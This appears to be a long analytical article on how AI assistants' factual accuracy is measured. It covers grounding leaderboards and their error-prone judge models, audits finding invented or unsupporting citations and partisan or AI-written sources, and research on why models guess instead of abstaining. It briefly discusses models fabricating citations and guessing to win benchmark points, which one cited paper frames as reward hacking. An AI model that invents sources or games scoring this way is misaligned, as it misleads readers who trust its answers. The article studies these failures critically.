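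FACTS Grounding, which Google researchers launched in December 2024, tests whether answers are supported by one supplied document. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces), a request such as a summary, and an instruction to use only that document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* counts a whole answer as inaccurate if it contains a single unsupported claim. This is far stricter than FActScore, where an answer with 49 supported claims out of 50 scores 98%. If every claim independently had a 98% chance of being grounded, an answer with 10 claims would pass FACTS Grounding 82% of the time and one with 50 claims 36% of the time.

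Under this rule, a model can score well by writing very little, so the researchers added an eligibility filter. When a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully supported but doesn't answer the question. Judge models mark such replies as ineligible, and ineligible replies count as inaccurate.

### The FACTS Leaderboard

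In December 2025, Google researchers combined an updated version of this test with three others. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes the parts:

- **Grounding** uses the same prompts as before, with new judge models.
- **Parametric** has 2,104 short questions that Wikipedia answers, which models must answer from memory. The researchers kept only questions that five openly available models had all got wrong.
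- **Search** has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps, such as adding up the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Every model uses the same search engine.
- **Multimodal** has about 1,500 questions on images. An answer must include the essential facts and contradict nothing that is known about the image.

The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four. The table gives the results for six of the 15 models, in per cent.

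| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 62.4 |

Companies have released stronger models since, so the table is more useful for comparing kinds of task than for choosing an assistant. The questions are also deliberately hard, so a score of 69% doesn't mean that 31% of ordinary answers are wrong.

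Google DeepMind (2025) emphasised that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. But it scored about five points lower on Grounding, so the older model might have been better for summarising contracts. Models can also get similar scores on the same part for different reasons. On the image questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro included the essential facts more often than GPT-5 but also contradicted known facts more often. Some models, including several of Anthropic's, lose points on Parametric because they decline many questions, although other short-answer tests reward declining.

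### How often are the judge models wrong?

The top score on the original grounding test was 83.6% when Google DeepMind (2024) launched it and 74.2% a year later. The researchers had replaced the judges by then, so the drop isn't evidence that models got worse. In a comparison with human labels, the original three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) approved between 32% and 56% of the answers that people had marked as ungrounded.

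The two newer judges also make many mistakes. The researchers tested them on 320 human-labeled answers, and the published precision and recall imply the following counts.

| Judge | Approved, of 68 ungrounded answers | Rejected, of 252 grounded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 69 |

Gemini's verdicts matched the human labels on 76% of answers and GPT-5's on 72%. A judge that approved every answer would have matched on 79%, because most of the answers were grounded, but it would have missed every ungrounded one. The researchers therefore selected judges with a score that gives equal weight to recognising grounded and ungrounded answers. Gemini and GPT-5 had the highest scores of the available judges, clearly above that of a judge that approved everything.

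These errors narrow the gaps between models' scores. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, a perfectly grounded model would score about 78%, the average of the two judges' approval rates for grounded answers, and a model that was never grounded would score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would then be close to the highest possible score. The rates can't be exactly the same for every model, since OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, below that minimum, though the eligibility filter may account for some of the shortfall. The published margins of about two points cover chance in the choice of questions but not the judges' mistakes, so a difference of a few points is a poor basis for choosing between two models.

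Models also tend to favour their own output, so the researchers use judges from more than one company. The original panel included an Anthropic model, but the current one has only Google and OpenAI models. Any remaining favouritism could put Claude and Grok at a disadvantage. On the Parametric questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge, but a panel that included o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking. These questions leave less room for favouritism because the judge only has to compare a short reply with a known answer.

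In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce errors by having several models with access to search debate each claim before another model combined their verdicts. This method did better than SAFE on several tests. Debate should help most when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on much the same web text may make similar ones.

### Checking sentences in context

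Splitting an answer into claims can lose part of its meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker might confirm both the victory and the reputation without establishing that the victory solidified the reputation.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences where possible. It marks which people, places and things in a sentence are factually linked. If these links form a simple connected pattern, it checks the sentence as a whole. If the pattern is long or falls into separate pieces, it checks each link individually, using the full sentence as context. It then writes a new search query for any link that remains uncertain.

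Testing a checker requires answers whose errors people have already identified. FastFact-Bench (2025) provides claims that people extracted from model answers and verified. Wang and colleagues traced these claims to the sentences they came from, which gave them 5,020 labelled sentences from 380 answers. ElementCheck had the best average score across the five groups of models they used to run the checkers, at a reasonable cost. This kind of test is valuable because it evaluates the checker itself, which most leaderboards do only in a small validation study.

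### Which facts matter most?

Weighting all claims equally can also give a bad answer the same score as a decent one. Ning and colleagues describe two replies to a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One correctly names the Zhuang but gives an outdated population figure. The other names the Han, who are the majority, and then makes three true claims about them. Each reply has one wrong claim out of four, so both have a precision of 75%, but only the first answers the question correctly.

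Jafari and colleagues deal with this through recall. They retrieve documents on the question and extract a list of reference facts, instead of setting K from the length of other models' answers. A judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, and the program combines the two ratings into an importance weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the listed facts that appear in the answer divided by the total weight of all the facts on the list.

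Suppose the list for the warfarin question contains the bleeding warning, with a weight of 1, and four minor facts about ibuprofen, with a weight of 0.25 each. An answer with all four minor facts but no warning has an ordinary recall of 80%, because it covers four of the five facts. Its weighted recall is 1.0 / 2.0, or 50%, which is better but still too high for an answer that could put someone in hospital.

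In experiments with six models, recall was lower than precision for every model on biographies and on a varied set of writing prompts. On LongFact, three models had higher recall than precision. Recall was higher for important facts than for all facts, so some of the low recall probably comes from omitting minor details that few readers would miss.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, Meta, 2026) presents GAMUT, a test of 1,813 questions that a person might ask while wearing smart glasses, such as what a dish is and how to make it. For each question, people and a language model prepared a list of what a good answer should contain. Unlike a plain list of facts, this list can require steps in the right order, or any two of several acceptable examples. Fixed rules then turn the list into simple checks for a judge model.

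For each check, the answer can meet it (M), partly meet it (P), miss it (S) or contradict it (C). The score is:

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

GAMUT penalizes contradictions more heavily than omissions. A cautious answer that meets six checks out of 10 and misses four scores 6/10, or 0.60. A bolder answer that meets seven and contradicts three scores (7 − 6) / (7 + 6), or 0.08, with each contradiction counted twice. F1@K has no such penalty for confident errors. GAMUT computes this score separately for critical, valuable and background facts, and weights them 60%, 30% and 10%.

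The results, from August 2026, are the most recent described here. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. Contradictions subtract points, so the score is not the share of facts it covered. Chen and colleagues report that the ranking changed little when they used other judges. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also proposed the questions and helped write the lists of facts, so the lists may favour facts that model tends to include in its own answers. Human reviewers would remove false items more easily than they would notice this slant, and changing the judge would not reveal it.

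### The same question in short and long form

Testing models on short questions takes much less work than testing them on long answers. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested whether results from short questions also apply to long answers. They wrote 3,000 factual questions on 600 topics and asked 16 small models each question twice, once alone and once in a longer request that covered five facts.

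A model's short and long answers were both right or both wrong in 73% to 78% of cases, and for every model, both were wrong more often than both were right. When only one was right, it was usually the short answer. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Min and colleagues had also found more errors towards the end of biographies, and suggested that writers usually put the best-known facts first. If the later questions here were also harder, that might explain part of the fall.

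Models were also more likely to get a fact right after getting several others right. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpreted this as momentum within an answer, but a model that knows a topic well would produce the same pattern. The largest model they tested had 12 billion parameters, so leading assistants may be more consistent. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a score on short questions as an estimate of accuracy in a long report.

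### Unreliable sources, one-sided answers and readers

A false claim can pass most of these tests if a web page supports it. Germain's claim to be the champion hot-dog eater among technology journalists would probably have passed VeriScore, because a search would have returned his own page. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker that can give less weight to doubtful sources. It might start a passage from a reliable source at a 99% probability of being true, and passages from other sources lower. Somebody still has to decide which sources are reliable, and none of the benchmarks above measures how well an assistant does this.

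An answer can also score perfectly while being one-sided, for example by citing the single study that found coffee harmful and none of the studies that found no harm. Recall would fall only if the missing studies were on the list of expected facts. Jafari and colleagues build that list from retrieved documents, so recall would not fall if the search returned only one side. GAMUT's reviewers could add the other side by hand, but its score still measures coverage of expected facts, not whether the answer gives a fair overall impression.

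All these tests also score answers without testing them on readers. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models alone named a relevant condition far more often than people using the models did, and a benchmark without readers would have missed that gap.

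## Do the citations in real products support the answers, and do readers check them?

Assistants from all the major companies now search the web and attach links to their answers. A citation can protect a reader from a false answer only if the cited page exists, supports the claim and is reliable. The sources together must also not leave out one side of the matter, and the reader has to check them.

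Each condition can fail for the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen. The link may be dead, or it may lead to a page about ibuprofen that doesn't contain what the assistant attributed to it. The page may be a supplement seller's blog. It may be accurate but omit warfarin, while the assistant doesn't cite the leaflet that covers it. Or the patient may never open the link.

Small failure rates add up quickly. Suppose 100 answers each depend on one main citation, and the conditions hold at the invented rates below.

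| Condition | Invented rate | Answers that pass so far, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page exists | 95% | 95 |
| It supports the claim | 70% | 67 |
| It is reliable | 85% | 57 |
| The sources are not one-sided | 60% | 34 |
| The reader looks | 10% | 3 |

Multiplying the rates assumes that the test results are independent, so passing one test doesn't make an answer more likely to pass the next. They probably aren't independent, since an assistant that picks poor pages may also pick one-sided ones. If all the faults fell on the same answers, 60 of the 100 would pass the first four tests instead of 34.

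Checking a citation matters most when the citation is bad. In the example, 66 answers fail at least one of the first four conditions, and readers would check about seven of them.

### Does the cited page exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in answers to research questions. When an address failed, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this test, each system invented between 3% and 13% of its links. In total, between 5% and 18% of each system's links were dead, including real pages that had since gone offline. The archive is incomplete, so a few of the "invented" pages may have existed.

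Deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary chatbots with search. But the comparison included only two such agents, and almost three quarters of their links came from Google's, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary chatbots. So a long report doesn't have to contain a higher share of invented links, and the difference probably comes from how each company built its agent.

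All the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models appeared to be invented, which suggests that the models were making up some addresses instead of copying them from search results. But about two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, which is a problem of outdated search indexes.

The share of dead links varied widely by subject for some models. In a second test with questions from 32 fields, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine and health care. In medicine and health care, 7.1% of GPT-5.1's links and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were dead.

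Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their citations before finishing. The share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. These figures leave out the 10% to 20% of links the program could not classify, often because a website blocked it. In a sample of those that the researchers opened in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, so perhaps another 1% or 2% of all links were dead. The researchers also classified 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented. The improvement is still large for a program of 83 lines, but it requires a capable model. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses the program had already rejected.

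Invented links are now rare in everyday use. Amani and colleagues applied a similar test to conversations that users had donated and found that 2.0% of the links ChatGPT cited from its search results were probably invented, as were 1.7% of DeepSeek's, 1.1% of Claude's and 0.3% of Grok's. This is the easiest of the five conditions to fix, because a program can test a link without interpreting the page's text.

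In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked each of four assistants 712 questions, and 8.8% of the answers cited no sources, leaving readers no link to check. Among answers to health questions, about one in nine cited none.

### Does the page support the claim?

By 2023, Liu and colleagues had shown that AI search engines often cited pages that did not support the engines' claims, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026).

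In the best-known test, from March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries (Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). The tools were wrong more than 60% of the time (Fortune, 2025). Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 67% for ChatGPT and 94% for Grok 3, according to Government Technology. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* reports that more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links. The tools rarely declined to answer, and a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

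The 60% is the error rate for identifying where a passage came from, which few people ask an assistant to do, but people often quote it as the error rate for ordinary answers. The researchers used only excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of a Google search. This makes the failures harder to excuse, because the articles were easy to find, but it also means the test can't show how the tools compare with Google on passages Google would miss.

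Three other audits are closer to ordinary use because they compare an answer's claims with the content of the cited page. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine products or modes and used GPT-5 to judge whether each cited page supported the statement citing it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check on research reports by 14 models. Amani and colleagues split answers into atomic claims and looked for support for every claim, including those with no citation.

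| Audit | What the researchers counted | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | Citations whose page supports the statement | 31% to 79% |
| Onweller and colleagues, May 2026 | Cited sentences whose page supports the facts, leading commercial models | 39% to 77% |
| Amani and colleagues, September 2026 | All claims, if the citation right after them supports them | 30% to 46% |

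The audit in the lowest row counts a claim with no citation after it against the assistant, and the other two audits don't, so its result doesn't mean that citations got worse in 2026. Many of those claims had support from a link elsewhere in the answer or from a page the assistant had found but not cited. The more worrying group is the 15% to 20% or more of claims that no retrieved page supported, which the model probably wrote from memory.

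These claims were also less accurate. On a factuality scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT's unsupported claims averaged 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims that their citations supported. The gap was wider for Grok (3.40 and 4.40) and narrower for DeepSeek (3.92 and 4.17). A language model with web search assigned the scores, so part of the gap may arise because claims that are easy to find online are both more likely to match a retrieved page and easier for that model to confirm. Still, readers have some reason to be more suspicious of a sentence whose source doesn't support it, though they have to open the source to find out.

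A quick glance at the source isn't enough to check a citation. In the reports that Onweller and colleagues tested, at least 94% of the leading models' links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the median model's cited pages supported its facts only 54% of the time. Someone who checks a claim about ibuprofen by glancing at a respectable page about the drug will usually be reassured, whether or not the page contains the claim.

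More searching made the citations less likely to support the answers. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of sentences supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and stayed on topic. This fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that research agents make most of their errors when they combine material from many pages.

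The method may explain part of the fall. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers' program applied it to every uncited sentence before it. A longer report may contain more sentences that the citation wasn't meant to cover, and each would count as a failure. Readers can't be sure how far back a citation reaches either, so the failures matter even if the model invented nothing.

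The DeepTRACE results need more caution. GPT-5's deep research mode had the best citation accuracy, at 79%, and its ordinary search mode had the worst, at 31%. But some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, so three or four statements per report should have had support. Yet the paper also reports that 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements had no support from any listed source. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in one place and 50.3% in another. These problems make the audit a poor basis for ranking products, though it is still good evidence that they differ a great deal.

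### Is the source reliable?

A page can fully support a claim and still be a bad source. One possible warning sign is that a language model wrote the page. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in answers about politics, health and the environment, and ran the text of 19,154 of them through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram flagged about 16% of them. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

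The true share of AI-written pages is probably higher than 16%. Pangram flagged none of the 200 human-written texts in a trial, but it missed about 31% of articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI content. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-written (16 / 0.69).

AI-written pages can be accurate, and some of the flagged ones were on government and United Nations websites. But they can make sources look more independent than they are. If one model generates a false claim, a website publishes it and another model cites that website, the reader sees a source that agrees with the answer, even though the same kind of system produced both. Readers would struggle to notice, because the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found no disclosure on any of them that AI had written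 it.

Readers may also be unable to tell who is behind a source. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of 168 answers by seven chatbots to questions about American elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but belongs to a political network. Only one answer called such a site partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the text named. One of these sites, The Alaska Navigator, belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, but a voter who clicked the link would have seen what looked like local news.

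NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it profits if people think chatbots' sources are bad. The prompts also involved 12 particular sites, and such sites would presumably turn up less often in election questions in general. The differences between chatbots are uncertain too, because each answered only 24 questions, which gives a margin of error of up to 20 points either way. That sample is large enough to separate ChatGPT, at 71%, from Grok, at 29%, but not the five in between. Asking the questions only once also adds noise, because assistants may cite different pages when someone repeats a question, as Sielinski found with Perplexity, ChatGPT's search and Gemini. But the choice of prompts doesn't affect the disclosure rate in the same way, and disclosing a site's politics in only one of 81 answers is a very poor record.

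Propagandists have an easier time when nobody else has written about a topic, a gap known as a data void. An invented scandal is ideal for this, because the only pages about it are the ones its inventor published. In June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on stories that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, had spread through fake local news sites. Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024) reports that the chatbots repeated the stories 32% of the time and cited his sites as reliable. A model that always cites a source can be at a disadvantage with such stories, because the false page may be the only one it can find.

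NPR found in its 2026 test that AI answers and ordinary search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. An assistant that gets its pages from a search engine will almost inevitably retrieve some of these sites, and readers who switch back to the search engine will still encounter them.

In election answers, poor sources and bias may now be a bigger problem than factual errors. In its audit, Forum AI failed 90% of the answers for at least one of these three faults, but only about 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). At least 54% therefore failed only because of a partisan lean or the choice of sources.

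### Are the sources one-sided?

Reliable pages can still mislead if together they cover only one side. ChatGPT cites only about 13% of the search results it receives, so it could choose the most persuasive ones, as Gabriel and colleagues feared.

DeepTRACE comes closest to a measurement. Of its 303 questions, 168 were about public controversies, and the researchers counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. In deep research modes, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Copilot. Among the ordinary search tools, Perplexity gave one-sided answers more than 83% of the time.

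Those rates are high partly because the questions were leading. One was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. An assistant that answers with the case for one side has done what that question requested. But GPT-5 also gave a one-sided answer when the researchers reversed the question, so two people with opposite views could each receive a cited report that agreed with them. Someone who words a question to fit what they already believe may not realise how much the wording determined the answer.

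The measure also covers only the text of the answer, not the pages it cites. An assistant could cite a balanced review article but report only half of it, and a reader who opened the article would find the other half. If the assistant cited only pages from one side, opening them all would make the case look stronger, and the reader would have to run a new search to find the other side. No audit has yet measured how often each of these happens.

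A long list of links can make a search look more thorough than it was. In the DeepTRACE audit, You.com's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per report but cited only a third of them in the text.

### Do readers look?

Readers usually don't check the citations. In 2025, the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

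Google shows summaries only for some kinds of search, so the summary may not account for the whole difference between 8% and 15%. Readers can also reasonably skip the source for some answers, such as the capital of France. We can't tell from an average over all searches how often people click when they ask about drug interactions. But if readers in the example at the start opened the source 1% of the time instead of 10%, they would check fewer than one of the 66 faulty answers.

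Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect people who don't check them. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Of those who saw citations, some got links relevant to the answer, and the rest got links the researchers had picked at random from other people's questions.

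People trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the links were random, though relevant links raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had a citation, or 9.8%. This figure overstates how much they checked, because it counts moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address, not opening the page.

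Participants who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations. Checking was also associated with lower trust in general, but this doesn't show that it made people more sceptical, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it.

Participants in the experiment had nothing at stake, and they rated answers rather than acting on them. A patient deciding whether to take a tablet might look more carefully. But if the result holds outside the experiment, an unchecked citation can leave a reader worse off than no citation, because the reader believes the answer more even though it is no more accurate. This is especially troubling for long research reports, in which around half of the cited sentences may lack support.

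### Who else uses the citations?

A defender of citations could argue that they are useful even if few readers check them, because a journalist or researcher who follows one up can report an error to everyone else. Every audit of citations in this section depended on the links. Without them, Germain could still have shown that ChatGPT repeated his hot-dog story, but it would have been harder to show where the story came from. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the false citations exposed the brief because anyone could look for the cases and find that they did not exist.

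This reply is strongest for answers that many people see. Suppose 1% of readers open the source. If 10,000 people read the same false summary, about 100 will open it, and one of them may well complain. But if a chatbot gives 10,000 people separate answers to different questions, each false answer has a 99% chance of going unchecked. Auditors can sample such conversations, as Amani and colleagues did with donated ones, and a company can fix a fault the auditors find, but the person who received the original answer will probably never hear about it.

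Automatic checkers could help that person because they can run before the answer appears. Testing whether links work is easy, and the results from Rao and colleagues suggest that companies have little excuse for not doing it. Testing whether each page supports its sentence is harder, because the checker has to read every cited page and judge models still classify many unsupported answers as supported. The checker would also miss information the answer left out, such as the warfarin leaflet, unless someone had instructed it to look for that information.

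## Can an assistant be trained to say when it does not know?

An assistant that recognised its own weak answers could withhold them instead of leaving readers to check them. GopherCite became more accurate when it declined the 30% of questions it was least certain about. Most models still guess. The best-known explanation is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which argues that some facts follow no pattern a model could learn, and that most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

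### Facts without a pattern

A model can learn the regularities of spelling from many examples, but no such pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that never saw the date can only guess among 365 dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

To estimate how often this happens, they used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training text mentions 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of those mentions are of birthdays that appear only once. Then about 20% of further mentions from the same kind of text should concern people the model has never met. A model that has only learned to predict text should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is:

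error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The term containing N subtracts about 12 percentage points from the 20% with a million examples, but only 1.5 with 100 million.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of poor calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, for example, 70% of them are right. Learning to predict text tends to keep δ small. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict its training text badly and have a large δ.

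The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it supports Weidinger and colleagues' point that cleaning the data would not be enough. But rare facts don't explain every hallucination. Models often invent references, even though publications are usually mentioned several times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, suggests this may be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Getting better at abstaining also would not stop a model from repeating a popular myth that it has seen thousands of times.

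### Why tests reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but developers judge their models largely by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the other gave a little. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and even one with a 1% chance scores better on average than abstaining.

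They proposed choosing a confidence threshold, t, and stating this scoring rule in the question:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t)

If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. With a 60% chance of being right, the model's expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

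Some school exams have long penalised wrong answers. The new part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty and apply it in the main benchmarks, instead of adding separate hallucination tests that few people look at.

Kalai and colleagues showed the effect of ordinary marking with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
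|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When neither model is given a stated rule, ordinary marking ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Because it declined some questions, GPT-5-mini gave about six fewer right answers and 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, a very good trade for almost any purpose except a quiz.

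### Objections to the paper

Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise say "I don't know". This program is a valid counterexample, but it would be too limited for most uses. The practical problem is how many questions a model has to decline to answer while still being useful.

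As models learn more and search better, there are fewer questions on which they have to choose between guessing and abstaining. But the problem won't disappear, because OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* correctly points out that some questions have no available answer, so accuracy will never reach 100%.

A more serious objection, raised in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. The GPT-5-mini result offers partial evidence, because the same model with the same knowledge declined 63% of questions under one set of instructions and 1.5% under another. This shows that guessing does not depend only on what a model knows, but it does not show that benchmarks taught models to guess. Human feedback could also be responsible. *On the Fundamental Limits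 of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If so, new benchmark rules would remove only part of the incentive.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks about ibuprofen and warfarin won't add that a mistake loses nine points, so the assistant has to judge the stakes from the question.

### Can models follow the rule?

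The same paper tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated thresholds. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

In a simple check, the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. With no scoring rule stated, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%. The method is less reliable for long answers. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, describe a model that gave a historical figure the wrong profession and wrote a whole biography based on it. Repeated biographies agreed with one another, but the model's answers varied when the researchers asked only about the profession.

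Smaller models barely respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers, they mostly ignored the threshold. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the wording of the prompt rather than from any estimate of risk.

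Larger models have a more useful internal signal of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained more when its internal confidence was lower, and was as likely to abstain as to answer at about 77% confidence. But it did not adjust this cut-off well when instructed to. Moon cites a finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure.

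Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model to decide when to answer. They rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, but this produced no consistent gain. A separately trained selector, which decided whether to show each answer, did better. On trivia questions like those it had trained on, the system answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. On a different set of questions, the system still scored worse than one that always abstained. This is a weakness for an assistant, because its users ask many kinds of questions.

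### Do the models of 2026 know more or abstain more?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers the score. When Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, launched it in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero. In the newest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54.

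The published figures allow a rough breakdown of each model's answers. The results for the older models come from earlier snapshots by Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
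| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

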